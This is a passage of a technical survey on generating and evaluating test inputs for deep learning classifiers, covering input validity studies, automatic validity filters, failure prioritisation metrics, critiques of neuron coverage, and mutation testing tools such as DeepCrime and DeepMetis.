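A program might start with a seed image of a handwritten 4 with an open top, which a classifier reads correctly, and bend the two upper strokes towards each other. As long as people still see a 4, an answer of 9 is a real failure. Once the strokes touch, most people see a 9, so 9 is the right answer, but the program still records a failure because it compares the answer with the seed's label. If the bending continues until the strokes form a knot that nobody would take for a digit, no answer is correct. The network must still choose one of its ten classes, and the program counts any class except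 4 as a failure.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person who knows the task can confidently assign it one of the task's labels. By this definition, the knot is invalid, while the closed 4 is valid even though people would no longer label it a 4. An altered image exposes a true misclassification only if it is valid and people still give it the seed's label.

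An invalid image mainly wastes the time of whoever investigates it. An image that no longer matches its original label does more damage if engineers retrain on it with that label, because the network then learns to classify a 9 as a 4. The same problem can arise with speed-limit signs, where closing the open side of a 3 turns 30 into 80.

Even a valid image with the right label may be unrealistic. Riccio and Tonella note that people may still recognise a digitally altered dog as an animal even when the picture looks nothing like a photograph. Such an image can expose a weakness in the network, but it is little help in estimating how often the network will fail in use.

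A simple safeguard is to limit the altered image's distance from its seed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists average distance from the original and manual inspection among the validity checks in published studies. But distance doesn't reliably show whether the original label still applies. Suppose an image of a 4 has 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and turning six black pixels white closes the top of the 4, making it a 9. The distance from the seed is √6, or about 2.4. Raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 leaves an obvious 4, but the distance is √7.84 = 2.8. A limit of 2.6 would accept the 9 and reject the 4. Duan and colleagues also clip pixel values to a range slightly wider than the original, which prevents extreme brightness but cannot detect that a 4 has become a 9.

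### Drawing the image from a description

Changing pixels directly can easily produce nonsense, because only a tiny fraction of possible pixel combinations form meaningful images. Some generators therefore alter a shorter description, which a program then turns into an image.

For digits, the description can be a set of curves. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, use a tracing program to turn a pixel image into Bézier curves, each defined by a start point, an end point and two control points. The generator moves one of these points by a small random amount, and a drawing program converts the curves back into pixels. The new digit still consists of smooth strokes on a black background, whereas a tool that edits pixels directly can leave grey specks all over the image.

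In the same paper, a driving simulator also works from a description, in which a road is a row of points along its centre line. The simulator joins the points with a smooth curve and draws the asphalt, lane markings and grass. The generator moves the points and rejects any road that crosses itself or leaves a fixed square. The simulator also supplies an oracle, because it tracks the car's position and can detect when the car fails by leaving its lane. Testers therefore don't have to choose a tolerance for the steering angle, as they do with DeepTest. These tests don't measure how well simulated failures match those on physical roads.

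Someone has to build these descriptions, and many images don't have a good one. Riccio and Tonella found no effective curve model for photographs of everyday objects. A generative model, a network that produces new images, can be used instead. It produces each image from a list of numbers called a latent code, which the tester alters.

### Pairs on either side of a failure

Riccio and Tonella built DeepJanus, the tool that moves these curve and road points, to find pairs of similar inputs where the network handles one correctly and fails on the other. They call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. A failure at the frontier is close to an input the network handles correctly, so it is more likely to be valid than one found by moving ever farther from the seed. The frontier also gives an idea of the network's quality, because a poor network fails on images close to ordinary ones,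 while a good one should fail only on images that people also start to find unclear.

The program starts each pair by copying a seed twice and altering one of the copies. It then gives the pair two scores. Let e(m) be the network's confidence in the correct class for input m, minus its highest confidence in any other class. This is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. For a pair with members m₁ and m₂, the program tries to minimise

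$$f_2=\begin{cases} e(m_1)\,e(m_2) & \text{if this product is positive}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If e is 0.5 for one member of the pair and 0.2 for the other, f₂ is 0.10. If a further change lowers the second value to −0.05, the product becomes negative, so the pair has reached the frontier and f₂ drops to −1. If both members fail, with values of −0.3 and −0.2, the product is positive again at 0.06, which steers the search back towards the frontier. For the simulated car, e is half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre.

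The other score, which the program tries to maximise, keeps the pairs tight and spreads them out:

$$f_1=\text{spars}(x,A)-k\,\text{dist}(m_1,m_2)$$

Here A is the archive of the best pairs so far, spars is the distance from pair x to its nearest neighbour in the archive, and dist is the distance between the pair's two members. In early trials without the first term, the search tended to get stuck in one small part of the frontier. The program adds a new frontier pair to the archive if the pair is far enough from its nearest neighbour there. Otherwise it keeps whichever of the two pairs has the more similar members. In each round the program selects the pairs with the best scores, alters copies of them, and replaces some of the worst pairs with new ones generated from seeds. For digits, it used 100 pairs and ran for 4,000 rounds.

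To test whether the frontier reflects a classifier's quality, Riccio and Tonella trained a good digit classifier (99.11% accuracy) and a poor one (84.34%). Crowd workers looked at 90 failing images from each. They read the seed's digit in 69 of the good classifier's failures and 82 of the poor one's. On those images, their average confidence was 0.46 for the good classifier's failures and 1.52 for the poor one's, on a scale from −2 to 2. In one of the good classifier's failures, the top of a 5 had curled into a circle, so it could pass for a 9.

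The good classifier failed on harder images, as the theory predicts, but most of the images it misclassified were still readable. Only one person judged each image, and that person was asked which digit it showed without the option to answer "none", so the counts don't separate images whose label had changed from invalid images.

For roads, Riccio and Tonella replaced human judges with American highway guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour, the simulated car's speed. Only one of the good driving network's 142 failures occurred on a road that met the guideline, and that road exceeded the minimum radius by less than half a foot. The poor network had 56 of its 229 failures on roads that met the guideline. The rule is objective and easy to apply, but it treats every tighter bend as outside the task, and a car may still meet one on an old mountain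 road.

DLFuzz, which alters pixels, did not distinguish the two digit classifiers when it started from the same seeds. Its failures were an average distance of 9.9 from a reference digit for the good classifier and 10.0 for the poor one. With DeepJanus the distances were 10.6 and 10.3, a difference that was small but consistent over ten runs. DeepMetis, a later tool from the same group, generates inputs that help a test set expose artificially injected faults.

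### Searching the codes of a generative model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution, so neighbouring codes tend to produce similar images. Sinvad, a test generator, uses this property by adding a random amount to one number in the code at a time and decoding the result.

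Other generative models also start from codes. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and another distinguishes them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, often guided by a text prompt that names the desired class.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search on all three kinds of model, with Stable Diffusion as the diffusion model. The search begins with a code whose image the classifier gets right and creates 25 variants of it. In each round the program produces the 25 images, runs the classifier on them and computes

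$$\text{fitness}(x)=\sigma_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\neq\text{expected}}\sigma_i(x)$$

where σ stands for the softmax outputs. This is the same margin that DeepJanus uses. A negative value means that the classifier has changed its answer, and the search stops. Otherwise the program keeps the 10 codes with the lowest fitness and fills the other 15 places with their offspring. To make one, it joins the first part of one code to the last part of another and adds noise:

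$$z'=z+\delta\,\varepsilon$$

Here z is the joined code, ε is a list of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, and δ is the step size. If the best fitness has not improved, δ doubles in the next round. Finally, the program clamps each number in the code to the range that occurred during the generative model's training. In preliminary experiments, this was essential for keeping images valid. Because clamping treats each number separately, a code can still combine permitted values in a way that matches no real image.

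The diffusion model was by far the slowest, taking about 1.9 seconds to produce one ImageNet image, compared with 0.02 seconds for the GAN. If the images are produced one after another, a round of 25 takes about 49 seconds. With the larger step size, finding a misclassified pizza image needed 12.5 rounds on average, which would take about ten minutes at that rate.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of trial and error with a tool called HyNeA. HyNeA attaches a trainable copy of some layers to the diffusion model and adjusts the copy's weights separately for every test case. It minimises the sum of how far the classifier is from predicting a chosen wrong class and how much the image has changed from the diffusion model's original output. The paper reports that people rated HyNeA's images up to 90% more realistic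 than those of two earlier tools. The 90% figure is the best result among several tasks, and a realistic image may still not match its label.

### What people saw in the images

Several research groups have asked people to look at the failures that generators produce. Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five tools on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers of generative models, and DeepJanus alters curves. Each tool produced 100 failures for digits, 100 for house numbers and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which had no model for ImageNet. All the seed images showed a 5 or a pizza. Two of the 220 crowd workers judged each image, either choosing the class they saw or declaring that the image did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella left out images when the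 two workers disagreed about whether they belonged.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of images that people judged valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that kept the seed's label.

| Tool | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
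| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | no model |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than invalid images. People judged 67 of 74 of Sinvad's house-number images to be valid, but only about six of those still showed the original digit, 5. A tester who relied on the tool's own count would have reported 100 failures.

DeepJanus's results depend on how well it describes the image. It describes digits as curves, which suits white digits on black, but when it redraws a colour photograph of a house number as a black-and-white outline, people often no longer see the original digit. DLFuzz did best on validity because its changes are barely visible, but Riccio and Tonella point out that a working camera would rarely produce them.

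DLFuzz makes changes that people can hardly see, yet even it kept the label on only half of its valid house-number images. The workers agreed on the validity of only 68% to 76% of the house-number images, depending on the tool. Some of the original photographs may also have been hard to read, so the generators may not be responsible for all of the lost labels.

Maryam and colleagues repeated the exercise with their three generative models and 364 participants, again assigning two to each image. The next table shows how many apparent failures people confirmed as both valid and correctly labelled. The searches began with 100 codes and used the larger of two step sizes.

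| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Altogether, people confirmed 363 of the 1,104 apparent failures, about a third. The diffusion model produced the most genuine failures on photographs and the fewest on digits and house numbers. Stable Diffusion was trained mainly on large colour pictures before the researchers adapted it to each dataset, which may explain its trouble with tiny images. The simpler models were better and much faster on digits.

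These validity percentages can't be compared with those of the earlier study because Riccio and Tonella removed disputed images before computing them, while Maryam and colleagues divided by all apparent failures, so every disputed image lowered the score. The one-third figure therefore somewhat understates validity if some of the disputed images were valid. An image on which two people disagree is weak evidence against a network, although testers sometimes create ambiguous inputs on purpose to test whether a monitor flags them.

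With the diffusion model, larger search steps raised the number of confirmed failures from 29 to 37 on small photographs but cut it from 15 to 4 on house numbers. Apparent failures on the house numbers rose from 66 to 95, so a tester who looked only at those would have chosen the wrong setting. The paper concludes that larger steps speed up the search and finds no clear evidence that they harm validity or labels, which is true of the photographs but not of the house numbers.

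Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied another way to keep images valid, which is to pull every code towards the average:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0<\psi\le 1$$

Here w is the original code and w̄ is the average one. If one number in the code is 2.0, its average is 0.5 and ψ is 0.6, the number becomes 1.4. Smaller values of ψ give more typical images. On handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 generated images without this pull and 20 of 25 with ψ at 0.6, but a measure of how different the accepted images looked from one another fell from 0.194 to 0.152. The pattern was weaker on small photographs, where accepted images rose from 13 to 17 and diversity fell from 0.424 to 0.383. With only 25 images per setting, the best value of ψ is uncertain, but the experiment suggests that making a generator produce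 more valid images can leave fewer of the unusual ones that a tester is looking for.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive rule that starts with no pull and increases it only until an image becomes acceptable. On digits, people accepted 15 of 25 images, and diversity was 0.252, the highest of all settings. On small photographs, however, the adaptive rule did no better than using no pull.

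### Filters that check validity automatically

Human judges are slow, so some tools try to detect invalid images automatically. Riccio and Tonella tested two such filters, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the network under test. The VAE learns to compress and rebuild this kind of image, and usually makes larger errors on other kinds. The filter rejects an image if the VAE rebuilds it too poorly.

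The two filters set the limit differently. SelfOracle, originally an anomaly detector for self-driving cars, fits a statistical curve to the rebuilding errors on the training images. The tester picks the share of ordinary images that the filter may wrongly reject, which was 0.01% in the study, and the curve gives the limit. DAIV needs a second set of images that clearly do not belong to the task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. It measures how well the VAE rebuilds both sets and chooses the limit that best separates them.

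Neither filter detects wrong labels, the most common problem in the human studies. If a 4 is altered until it looks like a clear 9, it resembles the 9s in the training data, so the VAE reconstructs it well and the filter accepts it with the label 4.

Riccio and Tonella report that the filters agreed with people about validity 78% of the time on average. A filter that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 90% of the time, because people judged 819 of the 914 undisputed images to be valid. The totals below add up the study's counts for all tools and datasets.

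| Filter | Valid images rejected | Invalid images rejected | Share of accepted images that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 819 | 0 of 95 | 89.6% |
| SelfOracle | 107 of 819 | 29 of 95 | 91.5% |
| DAIV | 216 of 819 | 40 of 95 | 91.6% |

SelfOracle removed 29 invalid test cases but also discarded 107 valid ones, raising the share of valid images by only two percentage points. These totals depend on the mix of tools in the study, and a filter would have more to remove if a generator produced mostly invalid images.

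### Do filters discard the rare cases?

Critics can argue that such filters defeat their own purpose. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input with a probability close to zero under the training data, so a filter that accepts only inputs resembling that data should reject corner cases.

The study supports this objection for simple images. In the digit dataset every background is black, and DeepXplore's changes often turn it partly grey. People could easily read most of these digits, but SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 valid ones and DAIV rejected 65. Both filters also accepted all 18 of the tool's invalid images, so filtering left the tester with a smaller share of valid images than before. Some of DeepXplore's lighting changes had made digits almost entirely white or black, and a VAE can probably rebuild a nearly blank picture easily.

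The same thing happened with DeepJanus's outlines of house numbers. SelfOracle rejected all but one of the undisputed images, including all 46 that people considered valid. These two groups account for 106 of the 107 valid images that SelfOracle rejected, and the remaining one was its only rejection across the other twelve combinations of tool and dataset. In effect, the filter responded to a picture's style rather than to whether it showed a digit.

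The objection fails on ImageNet photographs, but only because the filters accepted everything. The training photographs are so varied that the VAE learned to rebuild almost any texture, so the filters passed even the Sinvad images that people saw as incoherent patches of unrelated objects.

One reply to the objection is that a rare case need not look strange. A stop sign against a low sun behind an icy lens may be a rare combination of familiar shapes and colours, and a filter that responds to low-level appearance could accept it. But nobody has shown that filters reliably do so, and the grey digits show that a harmless change of background can be enough for rejection. A more lenient limit would not solve the problem either, because SelfOracle's limit was already set to reject only one ordinary image in 10,000.

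Riccio and Tonella suggest training the filter differently. Its training images could include slightly noisy copies, so that it no longer penalises a digit for a few grey specks, and it could learn something about meaning from human judgements. They also propose using filters earlier in the process. A generative model would produce new images, a filter would remove the likely nonsense, and a pixel-level tool would make small changes to the remaining images, or seeds. The filter would still reduce the variety of seeds, but it would no longer decide which failures are valid.

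Generators can also lose valid corner cases when they use the network under test as a filter. Merabishvili and colleagues start their search only from images that the tested classifier labels correctly and with sufficient confidence. Weissl and colleagues keep a starting picture of an object or a road scene only if the tested network recognises the intended class. Neither rule needs a human judge, but both discard valid pictures that the network misclassifies, which are already corner cases without further alteration.

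The safest use of a filter is to sort images for people to inspect. Checking every image by hand is rarely practical. *FuzzInsight* has 190,984 traffic-sign corner cases, and two people spending five seconds each on every image would need about 530 working hours in total. Checking a random sample of 400 images would take them a little over an hour in total and would estimate the share of genuine failures to within about five percentage points. People would still have to check each case before adding it to the augmented test set, because the sample can't identify which of the remaining images are genuine failures.

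## Which cases should be added, and how is the augmented test set judged?

A single weakness in a network can produce thousands of failures. If a network misreads stop signs in fog, a fuzzer that keeps varying the fog may save a hundred altered copies of one photograph and a hundred more of the next. Engineers would learn about as much from two or three of these copies. The traffic-sign fuzzing in *FuzzInsight* produced about 15 failures for every photograph in the test set, but that count doesn't show how many separate weaknesses caused them.

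Adding every failure would also make the test score depend mostly on how long the generator ran. Suppose a network gets 9,900 of 10,000 original test images right. Adding 1,000 generated failures lowers its accuracy from 99% to 90%, and adding 10,000 instead lowers it to 49.5%, even though the network hasn't changed. It makes more sense to add a limited number of well-chosen cases and report the results on them separately from those on the original images.

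### Grouping failures by cause

The cause of a failure is spread over millions of weights, so testers group failures by something easier to observe. The simplest way is to group them by the correct class and the class the network predicted. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls each such pair a fault type. A classifier with 43 classes, such as one for German traffic signs, has 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible fault types. A tester could group all stop signs that the network classified as "no entry" and keep a few of them.

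Failures grouped by their true and predicted labels are easy to count, but the groups match causes only loosely. Fog may make the network confuse stop signs with several other signs, so failures with one cause end up in several groups. A sticker may cause the same confusion as fog, so one group can also contain failures with different causes. The generator's log helps to separate the causes if it records the seed and the changes behind every image.

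Testers can also group images by similarity. A program compresses each image into a short list of numbers and puts images with similar numbers in the same cluster. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, applied such a method to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It produced 40 clusters, so by this measure 40 images, one per cluster, represent the variety of the whole set. Forty images are far too few to measure a failure rate. But if the clusters contain only confirmed failures, one image from each gives a tester a short list to start from.

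The result depends on what counts as similar. Kim and colleagues point out that a tester can compare pixels, compressed descriptions or the network's activations, and that two pictures that look identical to a person may produce very different activations. They also examined sets of noisy copies of only 100 CIFAR-10 images, comparing the activations with those from the full test set using a measure that is zero when the two distributions match. When all 100 originals came from one cluster, the difference was 0.0114. When the originals were a random sample, it was 0.0000587, almost 200 times smaller. A large set of altered copies can therefore be varied or monotonous, depending on the originals. Picking one image from the centre of each of 100 clusters gave 0.0000795, which was no better than picking at random.

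A greedy rule can choose varied cases without forming clusters. The program starts with any failure and repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. Suppose five failures lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10 on a line. Starting from 0, the program picks 10 and then 6, and leaves the near-copies at 1 and 2 for last. The rule may also pick invalid generated images early, such as a 4 bent into a knot, because they can be far from everything else. People should therefore check validity before the program selects for variety, or at least be ready to replace some of its choices.

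### Ranking images that have no labels

A failure found by a fuzzer is presumed to have the same label as its seed, but images from a car fleet's cameras are unlabeled. If people can label only 500 of 10,000 such images, they will want the 500 that the network most likely got wrong, so a program has to rank the images before anyone labels them.

Many ranking methods use the network's own uncertainty. The margin is the difference between its two highest class scores, and images with a small margin go first. Entropy takes all the scores into account:

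$$H(x)=-\sum_{c}p_c(x)\,\ln p_c(x)$$

where p_c(x) is the softmax output for class c. The two measures can disagree. If the scores for one image are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the margin is 0.05 and the entropy is 0.86. For scores of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the margin is 0.40 and the entropy is 0.95. The margin puts the first image ahead because two classes are almost tied, while entropy puts the second image ahead because its scores are more evenly spread. DeepGini, another common measure, also uses all the scores.

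Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim and two co-authors introduced in 2019, uses the training data instead. It measures how unusual an image's activations are compared with those of the training images. One version estimates how densely the training activations lie around the new ones. Another is a ratio of distances:

$$\text{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_1)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_1)-a(x_2)\rVert}$$

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, x₁ is the nearest training image of the class that the network predicted, and x₂ is the training image nearest to x₁ from any other class. If a(x) is 6 away from a(x₁), and a(x₁) is 4 away from a(x₂), the surprise is 1.5. The network has chosen a class even though the image is farther from the nearest example of that class than that example is from another class.

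Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, explain that a network may give a confident answer on an image unlike anything in its training data, so an uncertainty score ranks the image too low. A measure of unusualness, in turn, can miss an ordinary-looking image that lies between two classes. Their method, DuFP, therefore computes two numbers from the training images closest to the new one in the network's next-to-last layer. One compares the evidence for the predicted class with the evidence for its strongest rival, and the other measures how sparse the predicted class's examples are around the image. The final score is a weighted average of the two, after rescaling.

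Liu and colleagues look for instability instead. A training program can save a copy of the network after every pass through the data. Their method, NCIP, selects 30 of these copies and measures how far their class scores differ from those of the finished network:

$$\text{TVD}(x)=\frac{1}{2|S|}\sum_{m\in S}\sum_{c}\left|p_c^{(m)}(x)-p_c^{(T)}(x)\right|$$

where S is the set of saved copies, m is one of them and T is the finished network. If an earlier copy gives scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and the finished network gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that copy contributes 0.3 to the average. NCIP adds this instability to a term that is larger for small margins, after putting both on the same scale. It needs no training data, but a team that kept only the finished network cannot use it.

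### What the 2026 ranking studies found

To score a ranking, Li and colleagues use the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a measure from ordinary software testing. If M of N images are failures and they appear at positions r₁ to r_M, then

$$\text{APFD}=1-\frac{r_1+\dots+r_M}{NM}+\frac{1}{2N}$$

With ten images and two failures in positions 1 and 3, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A random order scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect order scores 1 − M/(2N), which is 0.9 here. Liu and colleagues use a similar measure but divide by the perfect order's score, so the best possible score is always 1.

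The NCIP study compared NCIP with 12 baselines, including random order, four uncertainty measures and two versions of surprise, on 14 combinations of dataset and network. The DuFP study used 23 baselines, 22 of them for ranking, on six datasets. Each of these six datasets had an ordinary version, a version with corruptions such as noise or blur, and a version in which half of the inputs were adversarial. Both studies included CIFAR-10, and the table gives their scores on its ordinary test images, multiplied by 100.

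| Ranking by | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 52.8 | 50 (expected) |
| Finer neuron coverage, best variant | not tested | 49.7 |
| Surprise, density version | 78.7 | 49.7 |
| Surprise, distance version | 94.3 | 50.3 |
| Entropy | 94.1 | 77.8 |
| The study's own new method | 95.2 | 78.8 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, because the studies used different measures and networks. The network in the DuFP study was 80.3% accurate, so even a perfect order would have scored only about 90.

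Surprise did almost as well as the best method in one study but no better than chance in Li and colleagues' study, probably because of how they used it. They divided the range of surprise values into buckets and ranked images by whether each filled a new bucket, instead of putting the most surprising images first. This method favors a spread of surprise values, including low ones, and gives little guidance once every bucket contains an image. Their result is therefore evidence against bucketed surprise as a ranking method, but provides little evidence about surprise itself.

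The new methods improve little on entropy, which takes almost no computation. NCIP and DuFP each beat it by about one point on CIFAR-10, though on one network for film reviews NCIP scored 84.4 and entropy 72.5. Li and colleagues also found that other recent methods, many of which need far more computation, had no consistent advantage over plain uncertainty. Each study comes from the developers of its winning method, so this last finding is easier to trust than the exact size of the winner's lead.

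Ranking by uncertainty failed on adversarial images. On adversarial CIFAR-10, entropy scored 50.8, about the same as a random order, while a perfect order would have scored at least 70. DuFP reached 55.6. Neuron coverage gave the best ranking on adversarial house numbers, at 69.4, perhaps because the attacks activated unusual neurons. The same method scored only 28.1 on ordinary encyclopedia texts, so a tester could not have relied on it.

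A ranking that puts failures first may still list many failures of the same type. Liu and colleagues therefore counted fault types among the top 5% of images. On CIFAR-100 with one network, NCIP's top 500 images contained 374 fault types and DeepGini's contained 360. Most failures in both lists were of different types, which suggests that repetition is a small problem for separately collected photographs, but it may be a larger one for a fuzzer's output. Near-copies of one image have similar scores and would be ranked next to each other, so a tester should group generated images before ranking them.

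### Does higher neuron coverage mean a better test set?

Once the cases are chosen, engineers need a way to judge the whole set. Programmers often measure code coverage, because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to networks by measuring the share of neurons that the tests activate. Pei and colleagues found that the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three classifiers. By analogy with code, the neurons that were never activated might hide untested behaviour.

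Neuron coverage is less like code coverage than it looks, because a neuron below the threshold still passes its number on to the next layer, while a line of code that does not run has no effect on the result. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, add that neurons in a layer work together, so counting them individually misses how their outputs combine. In their small demonstration network, images of a single digit were enough to activate both neurons of the last layer, giving that layer 100% coverage.

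Early studies found some support for coverage because adding adversarial examples to a test set tended to raise it. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a different explanation for such results. Tools that raise coverage usually also search for inputs that fool the network, and this search probably finds the failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title.

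Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tried to separate the two effects. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards even activation across a layer:

$$\text{new objective}=\text{attack objective}+\lambda\sum_{l}\text{div}(a_l,U)$$

The program minimises this sum. The function div measures how far the activations a_l of layer l are from an even distribution U, so a larger λ activates more idle neurons. By varying λ and other settings, the researchers produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They then measured how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network, for each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold. With two attacks and four thresholds, this gave 64 correlations.

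Only two of the 64 were strongly positive, which the paper defines as at least 0.7, and 33 were negative. As λ rose from 0 to 100,000, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and to favour certain classes. In one experiment with equal numbers of every digit, after the researchers raised coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the images as 8s. Images of an 8 activate many neurons, so turning other digits into 8s is an easy way to raise coverage.

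These results are strong evidence against maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against measuring it. The extra term and the attack both rely on the same small changes to the image, so fewer attacks would probably succeed even if coverage were useful for something else. The study also counts only successful attacks as defects, which leaves out errors such as misreading a sign in ordinary fog. The 0.7 standard is demanding, but a lower one would not support coverage either, since only 23 of the 64 correlations were positive. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider coverage useless.

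Later results are similar. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and co-authors retrained networks on images from the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not. BayesWarp found more failures than its competitors despite reaching lower coverage.

### Measuring whole layers

Yuan and colleagues responded by designing a new criterion, NLC, which measures how widely a layer's outputs spread and which neurons vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

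$$\text{NLC}_l=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\text{cov}(n_i,n_j)\right|$$

The covariance cov(n_i, n_j) is large when two neurons tend to rise and fall together, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. NLC needs no threshold. Its developers report that it correlated strongly with the variety of test sets and their ability to reveal failures, and that a fuzzer guided by it found more varied failures.

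In January 2026, Kim and colleagues published a critical review of this criterion. Their main objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds a test. Suppose two images produce activations of +10 and −10 in a neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Two more images with activations of +5 and −5 reduce the variance to

$$\frac{100+100+25+25}{4}=62.5$$

The larger set contains every test in the smaller one, so it cannot be worse, yet its score is more than a third lower. Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and updated the score only when a new test raised it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the program keeps them and finishes at 62.5, whereas if +10 and −10 come first, it ignores the other two and finishes at 100. When the reviewers shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below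 the highest.

NLC also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Although it was meant to reflect every layer, the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total for all the networks in the review. The reviewers suggest reporting NLC separately for each layer.

The review's most important point for corner-case testing is that a test set may reveal many failures and rightly have low coverage. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a set of adversarial images should have higher coverage than the ordinary test set because it reveals more failures. Kim and colleagues disagree. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually runs less code than a thorough set of tests that triggers none. Similarly, a set made up only of corner cases leaves most normal situations untested.

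If they are right, high coverage is no reason to accept a collection of generated failures, and low coverage is no reason to reject one as long as the original images stay in the test set. An image of a foggy stop sign may be worth adding even if it activates only neurons that other images have already activated. The reviewers recommend judging test sets and coverage criteria by whether they detect faults, either real or deliberately injected by a program. This recommendation follows from the argument, but it also favours the reviewers' own line of work, since three of the five had earlier helped to develop a tool based on injected faults.

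### Injecting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing began with ordinary software. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests on this faulty version, called the mutant. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If all the tests pass, they would probably also miss a similar mistake by a programmer.

A network's behaviour comes mainly from training, so the faults have to be introduced there. DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, offers 24 types of fault based on mistakes developers made in practice. For example, it can mislabel training images, delete some of them, add noise, choose a bad learning rate or remove a layer's non-linear function. It then retrains the network with the fault in place.

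Training involves chance, so two networks trained in the same way will differ slightly in accuracy. A drop from 99.1% to 98.9% could come from a fault or from chance. DeepCrime therefore trains 20 copies of the original network and 20 of the mutant and measures the accuracy of all 40 on the test set. The test set kills the mutant only if the difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and large enough relative to the variation within the groups.

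Many faults vary in severity. For example, DeepCrime searches for the smallest amount of missing training data that a test set can detect. It first deletes 99% of the data. If the test set detects the loss, DeepCrime tries 49.5%, and it keeps halving the remaining range. It also runs this search with the training images as the test set, and uses that result as the standard for comparison because a network should be most sensitive to the images it learned from.

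Suppose the training images reveal the fault once 10% of the data is missing, but the test set reveals it only from 25%. The training images then detect the fault over the range from 10% to 99%, a width of 0.89, and the test set over the range from 25% to 99%, a width of 0.74. The mutation score for this fault is

$$\frac{0.99-0.25}{0.99-0.10}=\frac{0.74}{0.89}\approx 0.83$$

For a fault that does not come in degrees, such as the wrong type of non-linear function, DeepCrime counts the variants that the test set detects. Its overall score is the average over all fault types.

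All this takes a lot of computing. If training one copy takes a day on one machine, training 20 copies takes 20 days. A search that narrows the range to about one percentage point repeats this seven times, which takes 140 days for a single type of fault. This much retraining is an obstacle for a large driving network, though not for a small digit classifier.

### DeepMetis

A low mutation score shows that the test set is incomplete but does not provide the missing images. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) generates them. It starts from a fault that the test set fails to detect and searches for inputs that a normally trained network handles correctly but a faulty one does not.

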